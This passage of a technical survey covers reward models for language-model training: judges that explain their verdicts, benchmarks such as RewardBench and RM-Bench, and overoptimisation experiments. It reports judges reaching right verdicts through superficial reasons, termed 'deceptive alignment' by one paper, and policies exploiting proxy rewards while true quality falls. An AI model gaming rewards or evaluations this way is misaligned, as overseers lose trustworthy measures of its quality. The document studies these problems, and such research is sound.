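Chen and colleagues illustrate the value of that imitation with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone chose the better-organised list. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, criticised that list for including symptoms such as vision loss, and correctly chose the other response. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so at least one of RM-R1's reasons is doubtful. Such flaws don't affect the reward, which depends only on the verdict.

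Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how common the problem is. They took 250 examples from each of four subject areas in a dataset where experts had explained their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons. The judge being tested lists its five main reasons before giving its verdict. Another language model then matches the judge's reasons to the human ones, using each of the judge's reasons at most once. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

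In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second of two responses and gave four reasons. The first response left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the second did not mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second response and found three of these reasons. The smaller o3-mini chose it too but found none of them. Its explanation counted the emojis as a strength and relied on the response's heading, "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters. Over the whole test, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's consistency was almost half that of o3. The best of 19 models found only about 40% of the human reasons.

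Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO in two ways, changing only the reward. One reward depended on the verdict alone. The other multiplied it by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k\,:\,\text{reason } k \text{ matches}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of human reasons. If there are four, and the first and third reasons on the judge's list match human reasons, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, the score is 0.16, so the formula favours putting the important reasons first. A wrong verdict scores zero, whatever the reasons.

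| | Before training | Reward for the verdict | Reward for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons found, general requests | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons found, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 18% | 62% | Under 1% |

Both judges earned the verdict reward at nearly the same rate throughout training, so a developer who watched only that reward would have missed the difference between them. Rewarding the verdict alone had led the judge to replace checking with superficial remarks that happened to go with the right answer. The judge with the combined reward was also more accurate on new pairs. The larger model's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on one difficult benchmark and from 75.7% to 82.0% on another. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it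 had listed.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but nothing in the experiment suggests an intention to deceive. The highest achievable score on their measure is also uncertain, because two careful people can prefer the same response for different reasons, and an expert may leave out a reason that seemed too obvious to write down. Even when the judge's reasons match the expert's, the match doesn't prove that those reasons produced the verdict. The judge's improved accuracy on new pairs is stronger evidence that it learned something useful from the explanations. This is plausible because an explanation contains far more information than a choice between two responses.

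### Training on human critiques

Written explanations are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to stretch a small supply. They used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a human critique. From these critiques they trained two helper models. One reads a new pair and lists the key points that a good assessment should cover, and the other marks each point as covered correctly, missing or wrong. With *m* points correct, *u* missing and *e* wrong, the assessment's quality is

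$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Three correct points, one missing and one wrong give a score of 6/9, or 0.67. An assessment with the right verdict receives a reward of 1 plus a multiple of *q*, and one with the wrong verdict receives 0. In the example with the two summaries, the assessments that checked the dose would now receive a higher reward than those that praised the tone.

The key points also help when every assessment in a group reaches the wrong verdict, which leaves GRPO no difference to learn from. The method then asks the model to revise one of the failed assessments, showing it the key points and the marks but not the right answer. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original, and GRPO can learn from the difference between it and the rest of the group.

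| Training | Average on seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | Average, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| GRPO on verdicts | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF, an earlier method that uses critiques | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Li and colleagues also measured how often a correct verdict came with a critique that shared no more than half of its core arguments with the human one. This happened in 17% of the Gemma model's correct verdicts, and in 26% when they removed *q* from the reward. GPT-5.5 compared the critiques, so these figures depend on how it interpreted them.

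Most of the benefit depends on the helper that lists the key points, and on continuing to train it. When the researchers froze it after its initial training on human critiques, the Gemma average fell to 66.7, slightly below training on verdicts alone. On the 48,000 pairs without critiques, the helper is rewarded when its points favour assessments with right verdicts over those with wrong ones. What counts as a good reason therefore depends partly on people's explanations and partly on whatever predicts their choices, which could reintroduce some of the original problem.

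### From verdicts to rewards

A chatbot's training needs a score for each of perhaps eight or sixteen responses to the same prompt, but the judge only names the better of two. A common solution is to compare each response with a fixed reference and score it by the probability the judge assigns to the word naming it as the winner. This works badly when the judge writes an assessment first, because the assessment usually determines the verdict and the probability is then close to 0 or 1.

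Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this wastes much of what a generative model can do. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same labels, and the generative one ranked pairs much better, though only it was also trained on the experts' written reasons. When they used the 3-billion-parameter versions to train a chatbot, the advantage almost disappeared. The chatbot scored 31.4 with the generative model and 30.5 with the scalar one on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares chatbots' answers.

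RRC uses the verdicts only to rank responses. In one version, the judge compares the responses with each other, and each response's reward is its number of wins. This raised the chatbot's score to 36.4. In another, the judge compares each response with a set of *anchors*, answers written in advance by a fixed model, and the score was 35.8. When eight verdicts were put to a vote on every pair, the scores rose to 37.8 and 37.5, respectively.

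Verdicts can form a circle, as when A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3, with eight votes on each pair. RRC picks the ranking that overrules the fewest votes. The order A, B, C overrules 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, C, A, B overrules 10, and B, C, A overrules 12, so RRC picks A, B, C and overrules C's narrow win over A. This is sensible if the circle comes from the judge's inconsistency, but if people's preferences are actually circular, as in a Condorcet cycle, the ranking loses real information about them.

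Win counts also don't show how much better one response is than another. If the verdicts are consistent, three responses always get two, one and zero wins, whether the best is far ahead or barely ahead. The rewards then contain only the order, like the choices of the perfect judge in the identifiability proofs. Anchors can restore some of the spacing, since a response that is far ahead may beat several anchors that the next one loses to.

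Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 verdicts. Anchors reduce this only if there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses. With 8 anchors, which Wang and colleagues found to work well, the total is 128. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) instead gives each response three opponents as soon as it is finished. Raw win rates would be unfair because some responses face stronger opponents than others, so the method corrects for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the machine's verdicts.

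### The price of an assessment

Comparing every pair among 16 responses to a prompt takes 120 assessments. J1's assessments are about 500 tokens each, so this takes about 60,000 tokens, before any voting. A scalar model would read each response once.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, save computation by having the model give several quick answers first. If at least 80% agree, the model accepts that answer, and otherwise it reasons at length. About 58% of their benchmark examples needed only the quick answers. The method relies on agreement being a sign of an easy question, but quick answers can also agree because the model overlooks the same flaw each time. It could miss a wrong dose in a well-written summary this way, which is the sort of error written reasoning ought to catch.

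Training is also expensive, and developers save money by taking labels and example assessments from other language models, which can disagree with people. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters compare more than 4,000 pairs of stories, then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to assess the same pairs in both orders. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The researchers used those pairs to teach their reward model how to write an assessment, kept the screenwriters' labels on the rest for reinforcement learning, and added new pairs on which several language models agreed. The trained reward model agreed with screenwriters on 68% of 500 test pairs. The added labels cost little, but they cover only pairs on which the language models agree, and screenwriters might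 disagree with them.

### Preference or prior knowledge?

A judge that prefers one proof because the other contains an error may have learned little about people from the comparisons. It needs to know mathematics and that people want correct proofs. Several of the experiments give evidence about how much these judges learn from human choices and how much they had already learned.

The starting models are already good at judging responses. In Chen and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 85.8 before RM-R1 training, 89.5 with reinforcement learning alone, and 91.4 with the full RM-R1 method. Most of the ability was therefore present before training on RM-R1's comparisons, but some of it may have come from comparisons made elsewhere, since the model's developers had probably used human preferences in its earlier post-training.

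J1 is a cleaner case because none of its 22,000 labels records a person's preference between the two responses. Training on them raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on checkable answers from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its accuracy on votes by chatbot users only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The training seems to have made the model apply what it had learned more carefully, which helps much more with spotting a wrong answer than with predicting what people like. The 8-billion-parameter model did improve on users' votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%. Before the training, it may have reasoned too carelessly to apply even what it had learned about people's tastes.

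The same explanation fits the RRMs' gains over their baseline, which were mostly in mathematics and code. It also fits the scalar model's lead over DeepSeek-GRM on users' votes, but not its lead on checkable answers. Scalar training may simply learn more from comparisons, because it adjusts a score directly on every pair, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a pair when all the verdicts agree.

EnGRICH gives the best evidence that people's judgements make a reward model more accurate. With the same base model and the same 60,000 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose steadily as more of the comparisons included human critiques. On a creative writing benchmark, where the model can't rely on knowing the right answer, the full method raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 62.8% to 65.7%, while GRPO on verdicts reached 63.3%.

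A direct test would train copies of one model on the choices of two groups with opposite tastes, such as readers who like spare prose and readers who like ornate prose, and then have both copies judge new stories. If each copy favoured the stories its own group preferred, the copies would have learned their preferences from the comparisons. If both copies still favoured the same stories, their judgments would mostly reflect what the model had learned before this training.

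## Benchmarks for reward models

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of prompts, each with one response labelled as better (*chosen*) and at least one labelled as worse (*rejected*). The same benchmark can test both scalar and generative models. A scalar model scores each response separately, and it is correct on a prompt if the chosen response scores highest. A generative model can also compare the responses together and pick the best. *Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the model is correct.

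With two responses, a model that scores at random is right 50% of the time. With one chosen and three rejected responses, each of the four is equally likely to come top, so chance is 25%. It isn't 12.5%, even though the chosen response has to win three comparisons, because all three use the same score. A score that has already beaten one rival is probably high, so it beats the second two thirds of the time and the third three quarters of the time:

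$$\frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 = \frac14$$

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Researchers used to test reward models on held-out pairs from human preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to about 60–70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses pairs with a definite reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Its 2,985 prompts come from existing tests of chat, safety, code and mathematics, and people verified the labels. The older human test sets form an extra section with half the weight of the others. Starling-RM-34B was the top model at launch, according to the announcement by Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark. By June 2024 it was fifth with a score of 81.4, and ArmoRM led with 89.0.

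A reward model could do well on some pairs by recognising the author's style instead of judging the quality of the response. In one set of chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and a weak 7-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. In the mathematics pairs, the chosen solution was a reference answer and the rejected one came from a language model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with four responses to most prompts. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users.

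| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model must notice | Who or what decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | False statements | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Whether the response obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct answer | A majority of models' answers, then people |
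| Safety | 450 | When to refuse and when to help | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Whether the response answers the question asked | Nobody for each item: the rejected responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | That several answers are equally correct | The researchers |

The Ties domain has its own scoring rule. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. A model that scores red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 3.0 passes both tests. If it scored green 3.2 instead, it would pass only the first, because red and green would differ by 1.8 points and green and brown by only 0.2.

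The final score on RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally regardless of size, so one Ties question counts nearly five times as much as one Focus question. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. At release, Malik and colleagues said leading models scored below 40% on Precise Instruction Following. In their updated table, Skywork-Reward-V2 ranks first with an average of 84.1, but it scores only 66.3 in that domain, compared with 98.4 on Focus. Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth on average but first in Math, with 89.8 against Skywork's 77.6, so the overall ranking could mislead a developer who cares mostly about mathematics.

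### RM-Bench and the pull of style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The model gave 4.48 to the correct explanation, 4.47 to a version made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

The benchmark measures this effect separately from knowledge of the subject. Its prompts come from public tests of chat, code, mathematics and safety. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so the author does not reveal which is right. The labels for code and mathematics came from unit tests and known solutions, while human annotators checked the facts in the chat responses. GPT-4o then rewrote the responses so that each had a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and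 lists.

Pairing three chosen versions with three rejected ones gives nine comparisons. In three of them the chosen response has the richer style (*easy*), in three the styles match (*normal*), and in three the rejected response has the richer style (*hard*). The overall score averages all nine and gives the four subjects equal weight.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
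| Imaginary model that judges by style alone | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| The 7-billion-parameter model of Xue and colleagues | 79.5 | 71.3 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The second and third models have the same average, but style influences the second far more. On hard mathematics questions, the 2024 leader was right only 28.4% of the time, so it usually preferred a wrong answer in a richer style. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the correct answer is plainer.

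In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) changed this bias by reweighting the training data. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect a reward model's errors on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to make it worse on the easy comparisons and better on the hard ones. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, but the average barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so it would not have revealed the effect of the retraining on its own.

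### Votes and checkable answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which scores reward models separately on human preference and correctness. The human preference part contains 16,038 comparisons made by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. A reward model is right when it agrees with the vote, and ties don't count.

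The second part uses 2,555 prompts from public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction-following. For each prompt, one language model wrote 32 responses, and the original test's checker marked them right or wrong. The reward model then has to pick the right response from pairs containing one right and one wrong response. Because the same model wrote both, the errors are ones it made naturally. Frick and colleagues usually dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, partly to exclude lucky guesses.

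They also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Reward model | Agrees with votes | Agrees when the shorter answer won | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 45.8% | 60% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 64% |
| Always the longer answer | 59.8% | 6.1% | 46% |

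The rule predicts votes slightly better than Nemotron and OffsetBias, although both models are much better at finding correct answers. A developer who looked only at the votes might reject both models in favor of a rule that ignores content. But the votes can't show how much of the preference for longer answers is a bias, because some users want the extra detail and others may assume that a long answer is a careful one.

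### The leaders in 2026

The table takes scores from the original papers and two mid-2026 sources. *Skill-RM* (2026) gives a language model a packaged procedure for evaluating responses and compares it with other reward models. Wizwand's *reward modeling* website collects published scores.

| Benchmark | Early leader | Leader in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | ArmoRM, 89.0 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (40M version), 97.8 |
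| RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 84.1 | *Skill-RM*, 85.0 |
| RM-Bench | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 70.1 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (40M version), 96 |
| PPE, votes | Athene-RM-70B, 66.6 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (40M version), 79.8 |

For comparison, a panel of prompted language models agreed with 68.6% of the PPE votes in 2024. RewardBench scores now do little to distinguish good models. On RewardBench 2, the 0.9-point lead could easily be due to chance, because the small number of questions alone gives each average a standard error of about one point.

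Wizwand also lists a score of 92.1 on RewardBench 2, but RewardBench 2 results don't always cover the same questions. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and uses 100 questions from each of the other domains to develop its method, which leaves only 60 questions for testing on precise instructions.

### Where people differ

A question with a checkable answer has the same right answer for everyone, so it can't distinguish reward models that learned from people with opposite tastes. The two copies imagined earlier, one trained on the choices of people who prefer spare prose and the other on those of people who prefer ornate prose, could both pick the correct proof every time yet disagree about most short stories.

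Benchmark designers often exclude such disagreements on purpose. Malik and colleagues' safety questions omit subjective matters and requests that treat the chatbot as a person, because opinions on the right behaviour vary. This makes the labels more reliable, but the score doesn't measure how reward models handle those cases. *UXBench Pro* (2026) similarly argues that current benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training instead of what different users prefer.

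A few very bad models can inflate the correlation between two benchmarks. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models, including three they had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with PPE's correctness scores and 0.89 with its vote scores. But the three reversed models did badly on everything, and without them the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 with correctness and only 0.46 with votes. The 0.46 is imprecise because the remaining 14 models all agreed with between 59% and 64% of votes, but it suggests that RewardBench 2 is a poor guide to which of two reasonable models better predicts people's preferences.

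The first RewardBench showed a similar gap. Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a chatbot trained with DPO and tested through its implicit reward, scored 97.5 on ordinary chat but 52.8 on the older human preference sets, where several ordinary reward models scored about 75.

The PPE votes do measure taste, but they pool thousands of people, so a reward model that perfectly matched a minority's taste would score badly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of giving each response a range of scores by letting the scores form separate clusters when people are divided. They checked the model against repeated human judgements of the same responses and found more such clusters where people disagreed more. A benchmark with one label per pair can't test this because it doesn't record how divided people were.

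### Doubtful labels

Language models helped to label several of these benchmarks, and their labels can depend on the wording of the question. For RewardBench 2's factuality domain, GPT-4o first labeled responses as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response to each prompt, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, so Claude had agreed with the label on every remaining item. Yet the same model scored only 73.3% on this domain when the researchers tested it as a judge. They used different prompts for judging, one of which allowed tied ratings, and this may explain much of the drop. Even so, some of these labels are evidently uncertain, which a score out of 100 doesn't show.

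Discarding disputed items also removes some of the hardest ones, and it can't catch a false statement that both language models treat as true. Planted errors may also make the test easier. Malik and colleagues found that reward models did worse on mistakes that language models made naturally than on mistakes they had been told to insert. RewardBench 2 uses both kinds, whereas all the factual errors in RM-Bench's chat section were planted.

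A Chatbot Arena user may vote for a response without checking a long calculation in it, and each pair of responses gets only one vote, so the data doesn't show whether other people would agree.

### Training on the test

A reward model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without being better in general. This is hard to rule out when the questions are public. RewardBench and RM-Bench share many prompts, which come from well-known tests. Frick and colleagues call leakage "a very real possibility" for PPE and suggest regularly replacing the votes with new ones.

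There is some indirect evidence that developers have fitted their models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models without tuning them to either version of the benchmark, and these models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models, which could happen if those developers had raised their scores on the first version in ways that didn't carry over to new questions.

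The leading vote score on PPE, 79.8%, needs similar caution. The relation between agreement and accuracy given earlier implies that a reward model could reach this score without having seen the votes only if two users shown the same pair would agree at least 68% of the time. This is plausible, but PPE has no repeated votes to check it against.

A benchmark can also influence training even if none of its questions are in the training data. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench's answers to weight each training pair, so their gain of 14.2 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons isn't an independent result. On RewardBench 2, which they held out for evaluation, the retrained model scored 1.4 points lower than before. A second version, which used separate targets for each subject, raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

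### Measuring the distance between rewards

Accuracy counts only the order of the scores, and only for the pairs in the benchmark. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct measure of how far apart two reward functions are, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first removes differences due to potential shaping, which don't affect the best policy:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

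Here *S* and *S′* are states drawn at random from the same distribution and *A* is a random action. If shaping has added γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward, the expectation adds Φ(*s*) − γΦ(*s′*), and the two cancel. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many transitions and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards differ only in scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

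It can detect differences that accuracy misses. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, the three outcomes were worth 0, 4 and 10 in one version and 0, 4 and 6 in the other. Both versions rank the outcomes in the same order, so a reward model with the second set of values would have perfect accuracy on the first but would choose the wrong action. Applying the second step to just these three pairs of values gives a correlation of 0.95 and a distance of 0.15.

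EPIC is practical when the experimenter has a reference reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard simulated walker whose designers wrote the reward themselves, combining terms for staying up, moving forward and avoiding large forces. Nobody has such a formula for a good letter. A developer could still use EPIC to measure the distance between two reward models for text, but a small distance might only mean that both overrate long answers.

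It is also difficult to choose the responses on which to compare reward models. Random strings of tokens are nearly all gibberish, so two reward models could agree closely on them and still disagree about every sensible answer. Responses from a particular chatbot are more relevant, but the distance between the reward models then depends on the chatbot, and training may push the policy towards high-scoring responses that it rarely wrote before.

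For text, the first step would be easy because it would only have to remove the free constant for each prompt. But the second step, correlating the scores with human judgements, would require people to give numerical scores to several responses per prompt, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

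## Training runs that test the reward model as a teacher

A higher benchmark score for a reward model matters little to a developer unless it leads to a better policy. To test whether it does, researchers train copies of one policy on different reward models and compare the results. They need a measure that doesn't rely on those reward models, because each policy has learned to raise its own reward model's score, whether or not its responses improved.

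### A large model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect throughout dozens of training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised responses against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored them.

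They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the policy generates *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning (here PPO) changes the policy itself. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small proxy picked as the number of candidates grew.

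| Candidates | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten candidates, but among a hundred it gave a much higher score to a wrong one. The gold score varies erratically on a single question, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

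### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had gone by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gain in gold score over the starting policy is then approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. In the curve for best-of-n selection, α is the gain per unit of distance at the start. In the curve for reinforcement learning, it is the gain at a distance of 1. The β term grows with distance and eventually pulls the gold score down.

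Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each term. Any proxy makes random errors, so picking responses with high scores partly means picking those whose errors raised their scores. If true quality and error both follow bell curves with equal variance, only half of the rise in the proxy score reflects better quality. This lowers α, but it can't make the gold score fall. The fall probably comes from responses unlike any in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

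The fitted values appear only on graphs, so the table uses invented ones for best-of-n selection, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Candidates | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.18) = 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.00) = 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43) = 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 × (1 − 0.25 × 3.16) = 0.66 |

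The peak is at *d* = α/(2β), which is 2 here. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α at 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a divergence (*d*²) of 7.4 to 20 and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

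More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons did. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

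A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Distances are also hard to compare between methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

DPO and similar methods overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

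The gold score can't reveal any mistakes that the gold model itself learned from people, such as favouring confident false answers.

### An accurate reward that trains slowly

A reward model can also fail early in training, by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to *reward variance*, which is how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy actually writes:

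$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank everything correctly and still have almost no variance.

Suppose a policy has three possible replies to the student with the late assignment.

| Reply | How often the policy writes it | True reward | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
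|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curt | 80% | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Random characters | Almost never | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The accurate model orders all three pairs correctly, while the inaccurate one gets one pair wrong by scoring random characters above the curt reply. Both models' scores span the full range from −1 to 1, but on the replies the policy writes, the variance of the scores is 0.000064 for the accurate model and 0.64 for the inaccurate one.

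In the simplest kind of policy, each reply has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that weight. One step of reinforcement learning changes the weight by

$$\text{step size} \times \pi(y) \times \big(r(y) - \text{average reward}\big)$$

Under the accurate model, the average reward is 0.984, so with a step size of 1 the polite reply's weight rises by 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.0032. Under the inaccurate model, the average is −0.6, so the weight rises by 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. The curt reply's weight falls by the same amounts. After one step, the policy trained on the accurate model writes the polite reply 20.1% of the time, and the policy trained on the inaccurate model writes it 32.2% of the time.

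Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The result concerns speed, and in the example both reward models eventually lead to the polite reply. The accurate model would also be better for best-of-n selection, which uses only the order in which the model ranks replies. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this.

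They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the compared responses came from the policy. To make a sixth, they moved the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards, which include ArmoRM.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
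|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one learned model worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' responses tended to train the policy badly and cause overoptimisation.

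After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because the researchers deliberately built a perfectly accurate reward that trains slowly. These runs used RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward. Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel the difference in speed in the example above but magnify any noise in very small gaps between rewards.

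The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies on four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

### Errors that harm and errors that help

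If an inaccurate reward can work better than an accurate one, some of its errors must do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on training.

| Error in the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A bad but common response scores above the policy's average | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
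| A response other than the best gets a wrong score below the policy's average | Usually harmless: training still makes it rarer |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless for a while: it has little effect on each update |
| A mediocre but common response gets a low score | Can help: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |

The last case follows from the update rule above, because a common response gains weight faster than a rare one with a higher reward. Suppose the rewards are 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and the policy writes the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. The mediocre response's weight rises by 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, and the best response's by only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. Once the policy writes the mediocre response nearly all the time, the average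 reward is about 0.8. If the best response still has a 1% chance, its weight rises by only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per step.

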